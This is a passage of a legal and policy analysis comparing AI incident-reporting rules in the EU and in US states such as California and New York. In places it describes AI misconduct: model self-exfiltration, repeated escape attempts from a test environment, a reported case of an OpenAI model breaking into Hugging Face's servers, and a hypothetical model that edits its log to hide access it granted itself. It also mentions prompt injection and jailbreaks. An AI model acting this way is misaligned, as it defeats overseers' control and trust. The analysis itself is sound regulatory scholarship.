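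It is harder to determine when those days begin. Suppose a dispatch system first sold in January 2028 ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, and the patient dies on 6 March. The ambulance service, which is the deployer, notices the ranking that day and tells the provider on 10 March. The article counts the days from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so the report could be due on 16 or 20 March. The later date seems more natural, because the deployer's knowledge would then matter only when the deployer has to file the report itself. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the deployer has to do so when it can't reach the provider, for instance because the provider has not answered within 24 hours.

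The definition of a serious incident also creates a difficulty because it includes causation. The dispatch company could argue that it was not aware of a "serious incident" until it knew that its system had contributed to the death. Under that reading, a company could delay its report by investigating slowly. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, which suggests that lawmakers wanted companies to report while the cause was still uncertain. The wording is even clearer for deaths, where a suspected causal link is enough to trigger the duty to report.

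After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. To protect the evidence, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The dispatch company might want to correct the ranking immediately to protect other callers. It can do so once it has informed the authority, because the article requires only notice.

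Reports go to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) in each country where the incident occurred. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If an incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission.

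The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reporting rules by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers, and to some extent users, responsible. These aims can conflict because fear of blame discourages frank reports.

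### What the digital omnibus changed

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply mainly from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment or emergency dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
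| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the test for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until that test applies, Article 73 has no high-risk systems to cover, so the most sensible reading is that no company has yet had to file a report under it.

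Older systems may stay outside the duty for longer. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. The exemption also covers new copies of the same version, so a company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version in 2029 without having to report serious incidents under Article 73. Many AI products change too often to stay exempt for long, but the exemption could also give a company a reason to delay an improvement. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

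The omnibus also changed who receives some reports. The AI Office, part of the Commission, will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office. A start-up selling a similar tool built on OpenAI's model would report to national authorities. The AI Office will also receive reports about high-risk systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider, or its legal representative, is based.

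This central supervision has exceptions, including AI for critical infrastructure and much of the AI that banks and police forces provide. National authorities still supervise these, even if the same company made both the model and the system.

The omnibus removed the direct duty for industrial machinery. Makers of AI-controlled factory robots will follow the EU's machinery law instead. The Commission must add requirements to that law that reflect Article 73, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Robot makers may therefore end up with a similar reporting duty.

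### General-purpose models under Article 55

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", regardless of how they are used. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* legally defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread at scale through the products built on them. A model that can help people carry out cyberattacks is one example, because thousands of other companies may build on it.

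According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes that a model is one of these models if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it. The Commission is reviewing this threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that used less computation but is just as capable. Releasing the weights openly does not remove the duty, so an open-weight Chinese model above the threshold would be covered if its developer placed it on the EU market.

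Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required developers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

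Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the final text. Its deadlines largely match those of Article 73, with one important addition:

| Result of the incident | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
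| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Normally 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day category includes "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention this, and it might not injure anyone or damage property. The code therefore covers a form of loss of control that both Article 73 and China's existing measures can miss. The code also states that harm to health can be mental, a question that Wang's announcement left open for chatbot users.

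Under the code, the reporting period starts when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. This is clearer than Article 73, but it can allow more time. If a developer reads about a cyberattack and discovers three weeks later that the attackers used its model, the five days begin at that discovery. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach is enough to require a report.

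The first report covers seven matters:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's role
- the developer's response
- what the developer recommends that the authorities do

While the incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. By then it should have analysed the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. It must keep its records for at least five years.

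The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss does not trigger a report by itself. But if a serious incident follows, the final report must describe connected patterns that the developer noticed in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. For example, if a model repeatedly tried and failed to escape its test environment, the AI Office might learn of those attempts only after a later one succeeded and caused serious harm.

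Under the code, developers should also look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by making it easy for users and other companies to report problems. These methods suit open-weight models such as Qwen, because Alibaba can't monitor every product built on Qwen but could run a reporting channel and follow the news.

It is less certain whether the duty covers models still in testing. The code refers to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A voluntary code cannot widen the law. This could matter in cases like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face's servers. Arguably, a test is no longer just development once the model acts on other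 people's systems, but the Act does not settle this.

### Who signed the code, and what the AI Office can enforce

Most of the best-known American developers signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 full signatories in a version from April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules. Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list.

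A company that does not sign the code must still obey *Article 55* and show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. For example, it could write its own procedure with different deadlines and argue that they are short enough. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but following the code does not conclusively prove that a signatory has met its legal obligations.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it could demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A company that launched a new model in October 2026 and failed to report a serious incident in November could already face an investigation.

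On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for Article 55 reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template follows the code's list of required information. A company that has not signed the code could use the same fields as a guide.

### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

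The Cyber Resilience Act has required reports since 11 September 2026, although most of its other requirements start in December 2027. Under Article 14 of the law as passed in 2024, manufacturers must report "actively exploited vulnerabilities" and "severe incidents". An actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw that, according to reliable evidence, a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. A severe incident is one that damages, or could damage, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could lead to malicious code running in the product or on its users' systems.

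| Step | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that programmers install on their own computers. At 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October 2026, the company confirms that attackers are using a flaw in the agent to steal passwords. It must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a fix on 12 October, the final report is due by 26 October. If the company had found the flaw before any attacker used it, reporting would have been voluntary, whereas China's 48-hour rule would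 require it.

The manufacturer reports through a single platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. The national team normally shares the information with its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. It can delay this for cybersecurity reasons, for instance while the manufacturer prepares a fix. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do to protect themselves.

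AI products fall under the law if they are "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. A phone app, a smart speaker and the coding agent above would normally qualify. Remote computing can count as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform a function, so the servers that run a chatbot app's model may be covered. A chatbot that people use only through a website is more likely to be a service and fall outside the law. Medical devices, cars and aircraft have their own rules, and software shared without any commercial activity is exempt.

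Flaws in models are harder to classify. The law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which need not be faulty code. If an attacker hides an instruction in an email and an AI assistant follows it by sending out the owner's files, the assistant's weakness fits the definition well. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write an insult probably doesn't fit, because the user hasn't broken into anyone's system. It's also unclear whether a partial fix, such as a filter, counts as the remedy that starts the deadline for the final report.

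Under the omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This applies to how companies build their products, and the reporting duties under the two laws remain separate. The Cyber Resilience Act has no general reporting exemption for older products. A manufacturer must report an exploited flaw in software it first sold in 2020, while the AI Act may exempt a recruitment tool that was first sold in 2027 and has not changed since.

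### Fines and confidentiality

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches Article 55 up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 300 million euros. The Commission must consider any commitments the developer made under a code of practice when it sets the amount.

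The penalty for breaching Article 73 is less clear. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same maximum fine for breaches of the duties listed in Article 99(4), which include those in Article 16 but not Article 73. Article 16 requires providers to have a quality management system, which must include procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider without such procedures could face a fine up to that maximum. If it had good procedures but missed one report, the penalty might depend on national law. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the omnibus closed this gap by extending the fines to breaches of any applicable provision of the Act.

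Under the Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities can fine companies up to 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking the reporting rules. They cannot fine small companies merely for missing the 24-hour deadline, but those companies must still report.

The Commission says that reporting an incident under Article 55 of the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Similarly, the Cyber Resilience Act provides that notifying does not by itself increase a company's liability. Neither rule gives immunity for the conduct that caused the incident. China's measures go further in one respect, because reporting on time can help a company earn a lighter penalty.

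Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep the trade secrets, source code and other sensitive information they receive confidential and secure. They can still use this information to enforce the law and share it with other authorities where the Act provides for that. The AI Office must publish its decisions to fine companies that supply the systems it supervises, and must name those companies. But the Act does not require it to publish individual incident reports, so companies may have filed reports even if none are public.

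Signatories to the code publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of the reports they write on each model before release, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. These summaries are closer than the EU's incident reports to the disclosure of safety risks that Wang proposed, because users can learn from them about a danger before it causes harm.

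### Overlap, vague terms and delay

Companies complain that one event can require several reports. If hackers exploited a flaw in a recruitment app in 2028 and copied thousands of job applications, the app's maker would have 24 hours to warn the cybersecurity authorities. Whoever controls the applicants' data would normally have 72 hours to notify a data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. If the leak also counted as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, the maker might have to report it under Article 73 within 15 days. Each authority would need different facts, and the staff who could provide them would also be trying to stop the attack.

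The AI Act reduces some of this duplication. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73 requires reports only about fundamental rights. A similar rule applies to medical devices. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes how the Commission would apply this to critical infrastructure, where companies already report under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. The Commission also asked companies for examples of overlap during its consultation. But a software firm that sells a control system to a power company may not qualify for the exemption, because the equivalent duty may fall only on its customer.

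Vague wording has drawn just as much criticism. DLA Piper (2025) reported broad complaints from industry that the definition of a serious incident uses undefined or loosely described terms, which makes it difficult to design a reporting procedure. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already questioned whether authorities could apply the threshold uniformly. The phrase "directly or indirectly", for example, is hard to apply when a credit-scoring tool wrongly rejects a loan and the applicant loses their home and then their health, because the tool is only one of many causes.

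The Commission's draft guidance tries to clarify the terms, separate the duties of providers and deployers, and explain how the Act fits with other reporting laws. Latham & Watkins concluded from its examples that the Commission wanted a broad scope. Broad examples help companies that are unsure whether to report, but they can also produce many reports about events in which AI played only a small part. Some of these reports are acceptable in an early warning system, since authorities may recognise a pattern that no single company could see. The system works less well if national authorities set different thresholds for reporting, because a rise in reports from one country might then reflect only a lower threshold.

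The late start is the most serious weakness for anyone who wants evidence about AI failures soon. The Parliament and the Council justified the delay by arguing that technical standards were late, that some countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities, and that applying the rules on time would have raised companies' costs unjustifiably. Companies need standards to know what to build, so this is a good reason to postpone detailed requirements for the design and testing of high-risk systems, but it is a weaker reason to delay reporting. A company can report that its system contributed to a death without a finished technical standard, as long as there is an authority to report to. Lawmakers could have started a simpler reporting duty first, as they did with the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules came into effect fifteen months before most of its product requirements.

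## What must be reported under US state laws?

California requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require similar reports within 72 hours, and Illinois has enacted a similar law. Congress has not passed a general duty to report AI incidents, so these state laws are the nearest American counterpart to the duty Wang announced. They cover far fewer companies and events than China's cybersecurity rules. Most incidents count only if they cause physical injury or enormous damage, and neither California nor New York imposes a general duty to report vulnerabilities.

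Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 objected to new liability for harm, a requirement to build a shutdown capability into models, and a duty on cloud-computing firms to check who their customers were. SB 53 drops all three and relies mainly on transparency.

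### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun training, such a model. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

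Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model above the threshold would have to report such incidents, but the act sets no fine if it fails to.

The definitions include no nationality requirement. Alibaba earns far more than $500 million a year, so it would be a large frontier developer if one of its models passed the threshold. However, California might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with little business there.

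A company that only runs someone else's model has no reporting duty under SB 53. If a hospital's chatbot is based on a frontier model and injures a patient, only the model's developer could be required to report the injury, and the developer may never hear of it. The hospital can report it voluntarily, because the state must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

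| Kind | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm |
| Loss of control | A frontier model escapes control, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

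A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

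These thresholds exclude some serious events. If an AI agent acting alone attacked a bank's computers and caused $300 million in damage but injured nobody, this would not be a catastrophe under SB 53 on the natural reading, because the damage is below $1 billion. A Chinese bank would have to report a direct loss of 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. A developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft to California if nobody is hurt, while the EU's code of practice gives its signatories five days to report it. The words "bodily injury" also exclude psychological harm to chatbot users.

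The bill's supporters narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis written for legislators two days before the session ended, lists this among the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns.

Deception is the only category of reportable incident that doesn't require harm. For example, a developer might use a model to write its own software, and its engineers might discover that the model edited its activity log to hide extra access it gave itself. The developer must report this if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even though nothing was damaged. China's incident measures and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act would not cover it.

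The category is still narrow. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, as well as open rule-breaking, which deceives no one. "Materially" has no numerical threshold, so the developer makes the first judgement about its own model. It could decide that the edited log was an isolated fault, and no outsider would know it had faced that decision.

California's AI safety law had an early test in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. The state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

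### Reports, secrecy and penalties

Developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's disaster response, within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act does not specify whether the developer must also file the ordinary report in that case, but a cautious company would do both.

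The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Unlike China's measures and the EU's code, the state laws do not require a final analysis of causes, so the office could learn that a model deceived its developer without ever learning how.

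Large frontier developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Internal use matters because a company may use a new model for its own research well before outsiders can examine it. The duty covers only assessments the company has carried out, but a large developer can't easily avoid it by assessing nothing, because it must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages risks from internal use.

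Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the state attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

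A company can face a penalty for failing to report an incident, making a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the best-known developers. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million.

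Because the fines are so low, the act depends a good deal on employees who speak up. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give the employee who made one monthly updates. If a dismissed employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

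California's AI law protects whistleblowers only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who discovers a cover-up does not qualify, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations, but it may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

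### What developers must tell the public

SB 53 also requires something close to the public disclosure of safety risks that Wang described. Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks, review them every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

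These documents are about catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply fully without warning anyone that its model sometimes recommends dangerous doses of medicine. The act also sets no standard for how good an assessment has to be. The Assembly committee described the bill as simply requiring developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

Outsiders can notice when a public document is missing. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law with its latest model releases. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Nobody outside the company and the state could make the same complaint about a missing incident report, because those reports are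 confidential.

### New York's RAISE Act and the law in Illinois

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to replace the entire text with California's law or veto it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed that the legislature would replace much of the text with California's but keep several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

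The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds for developers and its four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word. An event that falls outside the definition in one state will therefore normally fall outside it in the other. The main differences are in how the law works:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
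|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
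| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or as the developer decides | Quarterly, or as the office agrees |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act |

Suppose engineers at a large developer find the edited log at 10 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, and already have enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York's report is due by 10 a.m. on Thursday, and California's by 16 March. New York's wording also makes it harder to delay the report by investigating slowly, because the 72 hours can start before the company is certain. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads the act as requiring a developer to warn an authority within 24 hours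 if someone's life is in danger, and still report to the New York office within 72.

The New York office will have more power than its Californian counterpart. It can make rules to implement the act, and it may consider requiring extra information after an incident, which could add detail missing from the short initial report. Large developers must register with the office by filing a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and contact persons, and they share its running costs. A company that fails to file can be penalized $1,000 a day. The act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

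The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states, California, New York and Illinois, as having enacted oversight of frontier AI through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put California's SB 53 into practice, credits that law with inspiring the other two.

Vulnerabilities are the largest gap in SB 53 and the RAISE Act compared with Wang's three-part plan. Suppose a developer learns that a certain phrasing gets its frontier model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Neither act requires the developer to report the weakness until it contributes to a critical safety incident. The developer's published framework must describe its safeguards in general but need not mention this flaw. In China, if the flaw counted as a product vulnerability, the company would have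 two days to report it to MIIT.

### Models below the computing threshold

The reporting duty covers incidents involving a developer's *frontier models*, so which incidents must be reported depends heavily on the threshold of 10^26 training operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

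Under SB 53, those models are not frontier models, however capable they are. If one of them deceived Anthropic's engineers or caused a death, the act would not require the company to report it. California only encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models. The duties to publish risk assessments and to summarise internal risks also apply only to frontier models.

Anthropic may well remain a frontier developer, because training a single model above the threshold is enough, and Kaplan's word "most" suggests that at least one model exceeded it. The company would then have to report incidents with that model but not with the others. The act would not apply to a developer that kept every model below 10^26, even one that led the industry.

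The total number of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train and another 4 × 10^25 to improve reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered. If Kaplan's figures leave out some of that later work, SB 53 could cover more Claude models than his statement implies. A start-up that slightly adapts another company's giant model does not become a frontier developer, because the definition counts the computation that the developer itself used or intends to use.

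Outsiders can't easily check whether the act covers a model. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation used to build Claude models had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them might wrongly think the act covered a model.

The whistleblower rules are broader than the incident-reporting rules because they cover general-purpose models of any size, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. A safety researcher at such a company could therefore be protected when warning the attorney general about a catastrophic risk from a model, even if the company doesn't have to report incidents involving that model.

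The gap will probably widen. Algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed SB 53 would take half as many by January 2027 and a quarter by May 2028. A fixed threshold would miss powerful new models while still covering older, weaker ones.

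No Californian agency can change the threshold. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed this power, according to the committee's analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the legislature every year. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and they take effect only if the legislature passes a new law. No change to the definition was known in early December 2026. New York's office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the threshold is in the statute, so the office probably can't lower it either. By contrast, the European Commission can designate models below its own threshold.

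Lowering the computing threshold also has drawbacks. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would set it at 10^25. He warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. This is a fair objection to a law that relies only on a low computing threshold, since cheaper computing will bring more companies above any fixed number. The objection is weaker if the law also sets a revenue threshold, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties. A test of what models can do would track the danger more closely than computing or revenue, but a company might not know whether the law covered its model until it had finished training it.

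### Industry objections and the sponsors' replies

Technology companies objected mainly to having different rules in each state. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that varying state and local rules cause friction and duplication, and that clear national rules are best for the country. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53. Three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

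Anthropic also preferred federal rules but endorsed the bill, arguing that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. The legislature wrote in the act's findings that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. SB 53 also limits the patchwork by overriding recent local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers and by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard. New York's act has a similar option, but companies that use it must send the state a copy of each federal report.

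The Reason Foundation praised SB 53 for being narrow but raised a different concern, that the reports may become a formality. An incident report contains little information, which gives this concern some support. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators write stricter rules, but they also think California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

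The Hugging Face case strengthened the argument that the compromise had gone too far. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. No one can test that claim because the bill was vetoed, but the state's conclusion about SB 53 makes the general criticism hard to dismiss. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

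### Attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have been trying to displace these laws. President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, as National Law Review noted. In the order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and asked the federal communications regulator to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

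An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal attempt since that December to override state AI laws, argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is too broad as a general rule, because an agency can sometimes override state law if Congress has authorized it to. Congress can also do so itself, and SB 53 expressly gives way where federal law pre-empts it.

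The most ambitious attempt in Congress to block state AI laws was a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would block them for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the freeze applies to laws on AI development, which would probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

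In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Audits can examine a company's safeguards more thoroughly than a brief incident report can, but they are slower, and an auditor might not learn of a January event until June.

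Anthropic's own draft bill became public in October, when Politico obtained a confidential copy. It would block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. Safety advocates argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft left out some measures that the company would like to see in law, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

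Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to remain but think a federal standard is possible.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, is using its existing powers to investigate AI companies. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer law, and it had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding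 AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC's inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so it isn't limited by the state laws' thresholds of 10^26 operations or 50 deaths. The agency can subpoena information about near misses and smaller models that no state requires companies to report. But a subpoena creates no continuing duty to report, and the agency has to know enough about a company to ask.

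## How would the same event be reported in each place?

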